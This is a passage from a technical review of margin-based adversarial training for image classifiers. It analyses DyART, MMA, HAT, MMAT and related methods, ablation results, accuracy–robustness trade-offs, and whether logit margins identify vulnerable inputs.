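The soft boundary is the set of inputs where $\phi_\beta = 0$, and the soft margin is the distance to it.

The soft margin can't exceed the true margin. The sum contains the exponential of β times the highest wrong-class logit, plus other positive terms, so its logarithm divided by β is at least that logit. Hence $\phi_\beta \le \phi$ everywhere. At the closest point on the true boundary, $\phi$ is zero, so $\phi_\beta$ is zero or negative. If $\phi_\beta$ is positive at the image, it must reach zero on the straight line from the image to that point, no farther from the image than the true boundary. Training that pushes the soft margin above 8/255 therefore guarantees a true margin above 8/255, provided that the search found the closest soft boundary point.

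The bound tightens as β grows. With $K$ classes, $\phi_\beta$ is at most $\log(K-1)/\beta$ below $\phi$. Xu and colleagues used β = 5, which makes the largest possible gap 0.44 on CIFAR-10. MMA also uses a soft boundary, in effect with β = 1, and its gap can reach 2.2. A correctly classified image with a logit margin of 0.3 may therefore lie on the wrong side of DyART's soft boundary, in which case it has no positive soft margin to enlarge.

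The bound also depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose all nine wrong classes are tied at 2 below the true class, and the gap shrinks by 0.25 for each 1/255 of perturbation. The true margin is 8/255 and the soft margin is (2 − 0.44)/0.25, or 6.2/255. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the true margin at 8/255 but raises the soft margin to 7.8/255. Training can therefore raise the soft margin slightly without moving the boundary, though the soft margin can only approach the true one. By contrast, the frozen denominator in Elsayed and colleagues' loss rewards larger logits without limit.

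### The cost of a small margin

DyART charges each correctly classified image a cost that falls as its soft margin $R$ grows:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cutoff $r_0$ stops training from spending effort on images that are already far from the boundary. Combining $h$ with the formula for boundary speed gives the gradient of the cost:

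$$\nabla_\theta h(R) = -\,e^{-\alpha R}\; \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi_\beta(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi_\beta(\hat{x})\|_q},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the closest soft boundary point. The fraction is the exact gradient of the soft margin, including the division by steepness that MMA omits. The factor in front is the priority the image receives.

Misclassified images have no margin, so at the start of training the cost would apply to few images. DyART therefore begins with a burn-in period of ordinary training. After that, each update runs as follows:

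1. Compute the cross-entropy of the whole batch of clean images.
2. Select the images that the network classifies correctly.
3. Run FAB from each of them to find its closest soft boundary point and its soft margin.
4. Average the cost $h(R)$ over these images and multiply by a weight λ.
5. Add the two losses and update the parameters, using the formula above for the second one.

Xu and colleagues describe the exponential as a way to prioritise small margins. Their published settings are α = 3 and $r_0$ = 16/255, and with pixel values from 0 to 1 these give very little priority:

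| Margin | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | just below 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority $e^{-\alpha R}$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

An image on the boundary counts only 21% more than one at the cutoff. For it to count ten times as much, α would have to be about 37. If the code measured margins in units of 1/255 instead, the priority would fall twentyfold with each unit, and an image at 2/255 would count 1/400 as much as one on the boundary. The published weight λ = 1,000 fits the 0-to-1 scale better. On that scale, increasing an image's margin by 1/255 lowers its weighted loss by between 3.2 and 3.9. For comparison, a uniform guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3.

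With these settings, the loss is almost a straight line that drops to zero at 16/255. Dividing by the steepness can matter much more than the exponential. An image whose logit margin has a steepness of 3 at the boundary gets ten times the influence of one with a steepness of 30, because the same change in logits moves its boundary ten times as far.

### One batch, three updates

The methods behave differently on the earlier two-point example. The linear classifier $w \cdot x + b$ has the boundary $x_1 = 0$, which gives A = (0.2, 1) a margin of 0.2 and B = (−0.3, 1) a margin of 0.3. No classifier can enlarge both margins. We assume that both are below each method's target.

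The linearised loss with a frozen denominator raises the logit margin at the points themselves. For the parameters $(w_1, w_2, b)$, A contributes the direction (0.2, 1, 1) and B contributes (0.3, −1, −1), which sum to (0.5, 0, 0). The update therefore only increases $w_1$, which scales every logit and leaves the boundary where it was.

MMA raises the logit margin at the closest boundary point, which is (0, 1) for both points. The network gives each class a probability of one half there, so the two points' contributions are equal and opposite, and they cancel. The average of the two margins is 0.25 for any vertical boundary between the points, so moving that boundary doesn't change an objective that adds up margins. MMA's extra clean loss would move the boundary slightly away from A.

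DyART gives A a priority of $e^{-0.6}$ = 0.55 and B a priority of $e^{-0.9}$ = 0.41. The boundary moves away from A (speed +0.28) and toward B (speed −0.28) until both margins are about 0.25. DyART therefore produces a conflict here by design, shrinking the larger margin to enlarge the smaller one. Setting α = 3 has a visible effect in this example because the margins are several times larger than the 16/255 cutoff. At margins of 2/255 and 3/255, the two priorities would differ by about 1%.

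### What DyART achieved

Xu and colleagues compared the boundary speeds produced by one update of adversarial training and one update of DyART. A negative speed means the boundary is moving towards the point. Among the points with the smallest margins, 29.2% had a negative speed under adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART.

The exponential is so flat that it probably contributed little to this. Two other differences from adversarial training look more important. DyART follows the gradient of the margin, while adversarial training follows the gradient of the loss at an attacked image that may lie well beyond the boundary. DyART also ignores margins above 16/255, and it trains misclassified images, which influence the boundary most in adversarial training, only for correct clean predictions. The measurement again covers only a single step.

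In the AutoAttack comparison of WideResNet-28-10 networks described earlier, DyART reached 54.69% robust accuracy at 8/255, also ahead of GAIRAT and MAIL, while MMA reached 44.02%. The next table compares DyART's margins with those of the two methods that came closest to it.

| Training | Misclassified | Correct, margin below 8/255 | Correct, margin above 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14.35% | 32.45% | 53.20% |
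| TRADES | 17.08% | 28.64% | 54.28% |
| DyART | 14.45% | 30.86% | 54.69% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, DyART misclassifies about the same number of images and moves the margins of a net 149 of the 10,000 test images from below 8/255 to above it. A method that protects vulnerable points should have this effect, but the gain is modest, and 3,086 images remain vulnerable.

TRADES leaves 2,864 images vulnerable, fewer than DyART, because it misclassifies 263 more. It also leaves 41 fewer images robust. Whether that is worse depends on how serious an error is. The two methods are so close at 8/255 that another training run could reverse their order.

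TRADES had higher robust accuracy than DyART at 12/255 and 16/255. So although DyART had more images with margins above 8/255, it had fewer with margins above 12/255. DyART's margin loss drops to zero at 16/255, which would tend to produce this pattern because the loss doesn't encourage larger margins beyond that point. But TRADES also trains with a fixed budget and doesn't explicitly reward larger margins.

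Xu and colleagues also tested DyART on Tiny-ImageNet and again reported better robustness than the competing defences at various perturbation sizes. This dataset is a harder test of the soft boundary because it has 200 classes, which raises the largest possible gap between $\phi_\beta$ and $\phi$ at β = 5 from 0.44 to 1.06.

These are again net counts. A gain of 149 images could result from 1,149 crossing the threshold in one direction and 1,000 in the other.

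### Taking the method apart

DyART differs from the 2018 linearised loss in its burn-in, the shape of its cost function, its search for the boundary point, its soft boundary and its margin gradient. In August 2025, Brooks and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences matter. They trained a VGG-16, an older and smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and added the components to the linearised loss in stages. They left out the weight averaging and the ten million synthetic images that Xu and colleagues had used for their strongest models.

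For each configuration, they searched over training settings and reported the network that did best under APGD-CE with a perturbation budget of 8/255. APGD-CE is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that uses the cross-entropy loss.

| Configuration | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
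| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Linearised loss with FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

When measured by APGD-CE alone, the linearised loss with a large λ is the best method, nearly 16 points ahead of DyART. Under AutoAttack, it has almost no robustness. Other attacks found adversarial examples within the budget for all but about one in 400 of the images that APGD-CE failed to break.

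The frozen denominator is a likely explanation because it rewards larger logits, and a weight of 1,000 makes that reward strong. Large logit gaps make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which disables APGD-CE. The other attacks in AutoAttack either cancel the scale of the logits or don't use gradients. Brooks and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Rerunning APGD-CE with the logits divided by a constant would settle it, and robust accuracy should then collapse. They also used accuracy under PGD-type attacks to choose when to stop each run and which network to report, which would favour networks that mislead such attacks.

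This undermines most of what the study concludes about the individual components. Brooks and colleagues call the burn-in an effective trick because it almost doubled accuracy under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack accuracy was zero with or without it. The near-doubling also appears only in the networks picked for their APGD-CE score. Among those picked for clean accuracy, the burn-in raised APGD-CE accuracy from 13.17% to 13.30%.

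Brooks and colleagues also conclude that penalising small margins more heavily, as the exponential cost does, helps. With λ = 25, the exponential cost did slightly worse than the linearised loss it replaced, 26.78% against 27.64%. Its result jumped to 49.26% when λ rose to 1,000. They never tried the original loss with λ above 25, so their results don't separate the effect of the exponential cost from that of the larger weight.

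The cost function's arithmetic makes λ a more likely explanation than the exponential form. Below the cutoff, the slope of the exponential at α = 3 lies between 0.83 and 1, and the slope of the original loss is exactly 1. An exponential cost with λ = 1,000 is therefore nearly the same as the original loss with λ of about 910. The main remaining difference is that the exponential cost skips misclassified images. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the exponential worked by reducing conflicting dynamics, but they did not measure boundary speeds, and a network with 0.13% robust accuracy has hardly any margins above 8/255.

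Brooks and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that a more accurate estimate of the margin doesn't help. Using FAB distances instead of the linear estimate lowered accuracy under APGD-CE from 14.29% to 5.40%. Since accuracy under AutoAttack was zero in both cases, the drop may only mean that APGD-CE missed fewer adversarial examples on the second network. A better estimate is also of limited use if it can't be differentiated, and they don't explain how they obtained a gradient from FAB's distances in these runs.

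That leaves the margin gradient, to which they attribute DyART's 33.24%. The evidence is better here, because DyART was the only configuration with real robustness, and its two scores differ by just 0.28 points, so there is little sign of gradient masking. The explanation also agrees with the theory, since only DyART raises the logit margin at the boundary point with the correct scaling. Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient. The closest configuration in the table uses FAB and the soft boundary, but Brooks and colleagues don't list a version of it that also has DyART's exponential cost and λ of 1,000. The decisive test would have added those and left out only the margin gradient.

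The correct gradient isn't sufficient either. The DyART network with the highest clean accuracy in Brooks and colleagues' search scored 84.89% on clean images, 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack, so its margins were negligible. Xu and colleagues used the same objective with different training settings and a much larger network, and reached 54.69% with almost the same clean accuracy. The outcome must therefore depend heavily on the architecture, the training settings or both.

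Brooks and colleagues included no adversarially trained VGG-16, so their study can't show whether DyART's 33.24% is better or worse than ordinary adversarial training would achieve on the same network. DyART's clean accuracy of 72.81% is low for that level of robustness.

### The leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard created because it was unclear which defences, among thousands of papers, actually work. Bunzel counted 98 models in its main CIFAR-10 category (ℓ∞, 8/255) as of July 2026, all published between 2018 and 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%, close to DyART's 54.69%. The most robust model, a WideResNet-94-16 using the MeanSparse technique, reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. About 18% of test images are therefore correctly classified but vulnerable in that network, compared with 31% in DyART's.

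MeanSparse is applied after training and suppresses small variations in the activations of an adversarially trained network, but it doesn't maximise margins. Another high entry, which *Auto-ART* (2026) lists at 70.69%, used the TRADES loss on many images generated by a diffusion model. The leading results therefore come more from bigger networks and extra data than from a new objective.

This doesn't show that direct margin maximisation is inferior, because DyART's 54.69% came from a far smaller network without the extra images. According to Brooks and colleagues, DyART with synthetic images came close to the state of the art on RobustBench at the time. A fair test at the top of the leaderboard would require training the same large network on the same synthetic images with TRADES and with DyART. DyART would need more computation per update if its boundary search takes more steps than the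 PGD attack it replaces.

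## Can a margin be too large?

A classifier can also keep its label constant over too wide a region. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) argues that adversarial training does this along some attack directions, which lowers accuracy on clean images. In one comparison, the paper's method for reducing the excess margin raised clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over plain adversarial training but left slightly fewer images robust.

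A margin can be too large in two ways. Robustness at 8/255 requires a margin only just above 8/255, so a larger one is excessive if it reduces accuracy elsewhere. A margin can also exceed the distance at which the true label changes, and then the classifier is wrong about some inputs.

### Excess along one direction

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined how the boundary changes during adversarial training and found an "unwarranted increase" in margin along certain adversarial directions. The quantity differs from the input margin. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, who took up the claim, define the margin of $x$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 as

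$$m(x, v) = \min\{|a| : x + a v \text{ lies on the boundary}\},$$

and take $v$ from a PGD attack on $x$. The excess is the growth in $m$ beyond what robustness at the training budget needs.

The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all directions, so an image can have an excess in one direction and still be vulnerable in another. Suppose the boundary lies 20/255 away along one attack direction and 6/255 away along another. The image is vulnerable at 8/255, even though the boundary is 12/255 farther than necessary in the first direction. Removing this excess wouldn't change the input margin.

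### Helper examples

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a third term to the TRADES loss that is meant to remove excess margin. PGD first finds a perturbation δ within the budget. Yang, Kong and Kim write the helper example as $x + 2\delta$. According to *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, the helper's label is the class that a network with standard training predicts at $x + \delta$. At a budget of 8/255, the helper can lie up to 16/255 from the image.

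If the attack also fools the standard network, the helper has a wrong label and pulls the boundary back towards the image. This mostly affects images whose boundary is already far away. Suppose there are two classes, the helper is 16/255 from the image, and the logit margin falls by 1 for each 1/255 along δ. If the boundary is 20/255 away, the true class still leads by 4 at the helper, and the gradient has 98% of its maximum strength. If the boundary is only 4/255 away, the true class already trails by 12, and the gradient has about 0.0006% of its maximum strength. When the standard network still predicts the true class at $x + \delta$, the helper pushes the boundary outwards instead.

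Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helper examples "wrongly labelled". The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 54/255 apart, so a change of 16/255 is unlikely to alter what a photograph shows. HAT trains the network on false labels for images just outside the budget to stop the boundary from moving farther out.

The code repository *Helper-based Adversarial Training* gives a ResNet-18 an accuracy of 84.90% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.08% on attacked ones. Liang and colleagues trained the same architecture with several methods, including their own moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT), and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255:

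| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.50% | 47.67% | 35.83% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% | 33.24% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% | 38.67% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 48.49% | 36.83% |

HAT classifies a net 245 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than plain adversarial training does but protects 39 fewer, so the number of vulnerable images rises by 284. Plain adversarial training may have misclassified many of these images, and for them a correct label with a small margin is an improvement. Others may be images that plain adversarial training protected and HAT does not.

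The claim that HAT raises accuracy "without compromising robustness" is only approximately true. On CIFAR-100, HAT's published accuracy is 59.19% on clean images and 23.75% under AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, measured 56.56% and 25.02% for plain adversarial training on the same architecture.

A gain in clean accuracy also doesn't prove that excess margin had lowered it. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* uses the opposite kind of helper. It trains the network to give the true label to the first misclassified point that PGD reaches within the budget, which pushes the boundary outwards. Added to adversarial training with a penalty on overconfident predictions, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.11% to 83.99%, while AutoAttack accuracy went from 49.99% to 50.17%. On CIFAR-100, in a version that also perturbs the network's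 weights, clean accuracy rose from 56.60% to 62.50% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 27.08% to 26.57%. Part of HAT's benefit could likewise come from training on more varied examples.

### Smaller budgets for points near the boundary

MMAT varies the attack budget with the margin. Liang and colleagues' full procedure estimates margins with DeepFool on a network already trained at 8/255. The 40% of correctly classified images closest to the boundary get a budget equal to the largest margin in that group. The next 30% get their group's average margin, and the farthest 30% get their group's smallest margin. Misclassified images get no perturbation.

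To save time, the experiments used the network's highest logit instead of the margin. Images with a highest logit of at most 2 got a budget of 5/255, those between 2 and 6 got 10/255, and the rest got 15/255. The highest logit is a crude substitute, because adding the same constant to every logit changes it without changing any prediction. MMAT also trains the network to match the clean-image logits of a teacher adversarially trained at 6/255.

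MMAT thus gives the most vulnerable images the weakest attacks, while GAIRAT gives them the most weight. Raising the first logit threshold puts more images in the 5/255 group, which shows how much robust accuracy the model loses when trained with weaker attacks. Robust accuracy is measured under twenty-step PGD.

| Highest logit for a 5/255 budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct but vulnerable |
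|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.32% | 55.58% | 29.74% |
| 3 | 86.36% | 53.77% | 32.59% |
| 4 | 87.71% | 52.13% | 35.58% |

Moving the threshold from 2 to 4 increases the share of vulnerable images by almost six percentage points, more than twice the gain in clean accuracy. So training images with less perturbation shrinks enough margins, either their own or those of other images, to make the model less robust overall. With the threshold at 2, robust accuracy hardly changed with the size of the small budget, from 55.16% at 3/255 to 55.69% at 7/255.

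Liang and colleagues also estimated the margins of 10,000 training images. Despite its name, MMAT produced fewer small margins and more large ones than plain adversarial training, so its higher clean accuracy didn't come from smaller margins overall. TRADES had the fewest small margins and the most large ones, and its clean accuracy was almost two points below that of plain adversarial training. Liang and colleagues didn't report margins separately for the three budget groups, so we can't tell whether margins shrank for the images with a 5/255 budget while growing for others.

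### Has the network learned hard images too well?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, attribute the loss of accuracy to how the network's outputs change under attack. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the mean squared change in its logits, separately for images it still classified correctly and images it got wrong. After training on clean or randomly perturbed images, the logits changed more for the images it got wrong than for those it got right, but after adversarial training they changed less.

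Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training learns the failures "over-sufficiently". In their view, it makes the network treat the perturbation as noise, which removes the information needed to place the boundary correctly.

A less surprising explanation also fits the measurement. Suppose image A has a logit margin of 1, which an attack at 8/255 lowers by 2, and image B has a logit margin of 5, which the attack lowers by 3. The attack causes an error on A but not on B, even though A's logits change less. If the decline is linear, their input margins are 4/255 and 13.3/255. A fails because its logit margin was small to begin with, and a network may well respond weakly to changes in images that it classifies with a small logit margin. The failures also include images that the network misclassified before the attack.

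Their method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), encourages the network's internal representation $h$ to change steadily along the perturbation Δ:

$$\|h(x + \alpha\Delta) - h(x)\| = \alpha\,\|h(x + \Delta) - h(x)\|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This doesn't determine where the boundary lies. If the logit margin falls linearly from 2 to −2 over 8/255, it crosses zero at 4/255. A curved path between the same values could cross at 2/255 or 6/255, so straightening it could enlarge or shrink the margin. In a comparison that Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled for a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, RPAT reached 82.27% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT, a 2023 method.

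*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) defines a boundary sample as a correctly classified image that an attack of 0.8/255, one-tenth the usual budget, can break. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, cutting the perturbation of these samples to 0.8/255 or to zero had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Cutting the perturbation of the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness.

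They infer that varying the perturbation of boundary samples matters little for learning robustness. But boundary samples are probably a small group. In Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained network, 17.4% of test images had margins between 0 and 4/255. If those margins were evenly spread, only about 3.5% of images would have margins below 0.8/255. Few of these would have reached 8/255 under any training method, so robust accuracy at 8/255 would barely change even if their margins doubled or halved.

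Margins can still grow past 0.8/255 under the reduced budget, because the method selects boundary samples using the current network, and an image whose margin exceeds that threshold gets the full perturbation again. Ding and colleagues' theory suggests the reduced budget might even help, since training controls the boundary more directly the closer the budget is to the margin. Nobody has reported tracking these images to see whether their margins grow faster.

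The complete method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), adds a consistency term. It attacks two randomly altered versions of an image, mixes the results, and trains the network so that its prediction on the mixture matches its clean predictions mixed in the same way. Compared with plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. A version built on ReBAT reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy, gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points over ReBAT alone. These gains are small, but clean and AutoAttack accuracy improved together in both comparisons.

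### When the true label changes

Let $T(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest input with a different true label. If a classifier's margin $R(x)$ exceeds $T(x)$, it gives the label of $x$ to some input whose true label is different. Researchers call this excessive invariance. It counts as a success under robust accuracy, which is defined as if the true label were the same everywhere within the perturbation budget.

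Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, exploited this on MNIST. Their attacks made small changes that altered which digit human labellers saw, while the networks kept their original predictions. The attacks worked even on networks with certificates proving that the prediction could not change within the budget, so the certificates guaranteed these errors. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples also made networks more prone to these mistakes.

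At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, no classifier can be robust on both images of MNIST's closest pair with different labels. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair leaves room for margins of 27/255. An image might become ambiguous well before it matches a photograph of another class, so a margin of 27/255 may be too large for some images. Still, excessive invariance is a much weaker objection to a margin of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 than to one of 0.4 on MNIST.

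### Does the task force the accuracy cost?

If the classes overlap, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how large it must be in the worst case. In their analysis there are two classes, and $\eta(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class 1. The best clean classifier picks the likelier class everywhere. For any classifier $f$, let $E_0$ be its clean error above that optimum, $E_r$ its error under ℓ2 attacks of size $r$ above the same optimum, and $B_r$ the probability that $f$ assigns both labels within distance $r$ of a random input. Then

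$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_0 + B_r) \le E_r \le E_0 + B_r.$$

This holds for every classifier and every distribution. A robust classifier must therefore have few inputs near its boundary, and it may have to ignore real structure in the data to achieve that.

For example, let inputs be uniform on a line from 0 to 1. Class 1 has a probability of 0.6 inside an interval of width 0.1 in the middle, and 0.4 elsewhere. A classifier that predicts the more likely class at each point has two boundaries. At $r$ = 0.01, 4% of inputs are within reach of a boundary, and an attack raises their error rate from 0.4 to 1, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the overall error. A classifier that ignores the interval and never predicts class 1 has 2 points more clean error than the first, but it has no boundary to attack, so its error under attack is 0.4 points lower. At $r$ = 0.005, an attack adds only 1.2 points to the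 first classifier's error, so the first classifier has the lower error under attack.

The general theorems need further assumptions:

- $\eta$ is smooth, possibly to different degrees in different directions.
- The data have a density bounded above and away from zero on the whole unit cube.
- The probability that $\eta$ lies within $t$ of one half is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. Statisticians call this a "margin condition", but it concerns uncertain labels, not distances.
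- $\alpha$ and the smoothness stay within limits that allow the likelier class to change inside the cube.

Let β be the smoothness in the roughest direction. When αβ < 1, the smallest achievable $E_r$ is of order $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ for the worst distribution in this family, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. When αβ > 1, it is of order $r$.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also proved a trade-off for β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. Over a range of attack sizes, no learning method can achieve the best worst-case rates for both clean error and error under attack. In their one-dimensional example, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and $r = n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ training examples, requiring the best clean rate raises the error under attack from order $n^{-3/8}$ to order $n^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, the ratio is $n^{1/24}$, or only about 1.6 for 50,000 examples.

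We can conclude little about CIFAR-10 from these results. A density above zero everywhere leaves no gap between the classes, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found gaps in CIFAR-10 wide enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at the usual perturbation budgets. The learning rates are also uninformative in high dimension. With 3,072 input values, 50,000 examples, β = 1 in every direction and α = 1/2, the term for learning from limited data is 0.995, again ignoring constants.

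Experiments suggest that much of the present loss of clean accuracy comes from the training method and a shortage of data. Using images from a diffusion model and a modified training recipe, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reached 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18. With additional real images, they reached 89.02% and 57.67%. Both networks had higher clean and robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 trained without extra data. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, close to the 95.25% of Paiton and colleagues' standard network.

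A shortage of data can cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when a classifier with both exists. Wang, Ye and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness to ℓ∞ attacks of size ε grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. With fewer examples, every learning method has a robust error close to one half.

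None of this rules out a smaller, unavoidable loss of accuracy on truly ambiguous images, or at budgets much larger than 8/255. When Ding and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255, the share of misclassified CIFAR-10 images rose from 14.9% to 31.1%. The training images are still far enough apart to allow margins of that size, so their spacing doesn't explain the increase.

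## Can the network's outputs show which points have small margins?

Logit margins take far less computation than input margins, so they would be a quick way to find vulnerable images if both margins ranked images in the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues found in 2024 that the two rankings nearly match in most adversarially trained networks. The rankings matched poorly in two networks, which were trained with MMA and DyART, the methods that enlarge input margins directly.

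They call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

$$R(x_1) \le R(x_2) \iff \phi(x_1) \le \phi(x_2).$$

Here both margins refer to the class the network predicts, not the true class. Comparing them therefore requires no labels, and misclassified images also have positive margins. A small margin is a sign that a prediction is fragile, not that it is wrong.

### One threshold for every budget

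Their main theorem is that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin lets a detector separate the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones without error.

For the first half, we set the threshold to the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable input has an input margin no larger than that input's, so by consistency its logit margin is no larger than the threshold. Every robust input has a larger input margin and therefore a logit margin above the threshold.

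An example with two images shows the second half. Suppose image A has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 2, while image B has an input margin of 5/255 and a logit margin of 3. At a budget of 8/255, only B is vulnerable, but any threshold high enough to flag B also flags A. A threshold can classify both images correctly at a budget of 4/255, where both are robust, and at 12/255, where both are vulnerable. Whenever the logit margins of two images are in the opposite order to their input margins, detection fails at budgets between the two input margins.

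The proof doesn't account for exact ties, though this makes no practical difference. Two images with equal input margins but different logit margins violate the definition, even though they fall on the same side of every budget.

### How closely the rankings agree

No real network orders every pair of images correctly, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well the two margins agree with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that about seven pairs in eight are in the same order. For detection at 8/255 they used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, where guessing would score 50%.

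They used their FAB distances for 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, most of them from RobustBench. Without MMA and DyART, τ ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was above 94% for all of these networks except the one trained with MART, where it was 93%. The table's last column gives the share of robust images that a detector would wrongly flag if its threshold caught 95% of the vulnerable ones.

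| Network | Robust accuracy | τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 36.9% | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 42.2% | 0.74 | 94.6% | 30.9% |
| MART, ResNet-18 | 39.1% | 0.68 | 93.0% | 29.8% |
| Most robust of the 19 | 67.7% | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% |
| HAT, CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |
| DyART | 63.9% | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
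| MMA | 41.4% | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |

The AUROC can be high even when τ is modest, because it doesn't depend on the order of images on the same side of the budget. Suppose four images have input margins of 2, 4, 10 and 12 (in units of 1/255) and logit margins of 2, 1, 4 and 3. Two of the six pairs are in the wrong order, so τ is 0.33. But at a budget of 8, both vulnerable images have smaller logit margins than both robust ones, so the AUROC is 100%. At a budget of 3, it drops to 67%.

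Consistency did not depend on robust accuracy. The network trained with plain adversarial training and the most robust CIFAR-10 network had almost the same τ, although their robust accuracies differed by 31 percentage points. This can happen because τ depends only on how the points are ranked. Doubling every input margin would raise robust accuracy at 8/255 and leave τ unchanged.

The detector needs a separate threshold for each network. Among the consistent CIFAR-10 networks, the logit-margin threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0. Setting the threshold requires first attacking a sample of images.

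Ngnawé and colleagues also used such a sample to estimate robust accuracy. They attacked a few hundred images, chose a logit-margin threshold that reproduced the sample's robust accuracy, and counted how many of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified with a margin above it. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most CIFAR-10 networks. Just counting how many of 300 random images resist the attack would give an average error of about 2.3 points, so the logit margins add little here. They are more useful for choosing which images to attack fully or verify formally.

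### Why did MMA and DyART fail?

For these two networks, a detector that catches 95% of vulnerable images also flags more than four-fifths of the robust ones, too many for it to be useful.

One possible cause is the last layer. The network computes each class's logit from the final hidden features with a weight vector $w_j$, so the distance in feature space to the boundary with class $j$ is

$$\frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q},$$

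where $i$ is the predicted class. The logit margin is proportional to the smallest of these distances only if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this by using the exact feature-space distance instead of the logit margin. It raised τ from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART, so unequal spacing explains very little.

The other explanations are untested. The FAB distances are known to have large errors for the MMA network, which could lower τ. These errors are unlikely to be the only cause of the low τ, because a different score computed from the same network agrees much better with the same distances, as described below.

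Whether a network's confidence reflects its margins may depend on the training objective. In MMA and DyART, a separate loss on clean images mostly determines the logits at the image itself, and this loss can make the network more confident about an image whether its boundary is near or far. In TRADES, the second term ties those logits to the outputs at a perturbed copy of the image, which may keep confidence related to the distance from the boundary.

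Margin maximisation itself may not be the cause of the failures, since an MMA network trained for ℓ2 attacks had a τ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The comparison includes only one weak MMA network, one fairly consistent one and one DyART network, so the failures could come from the particular training runs.

### Learning a better score

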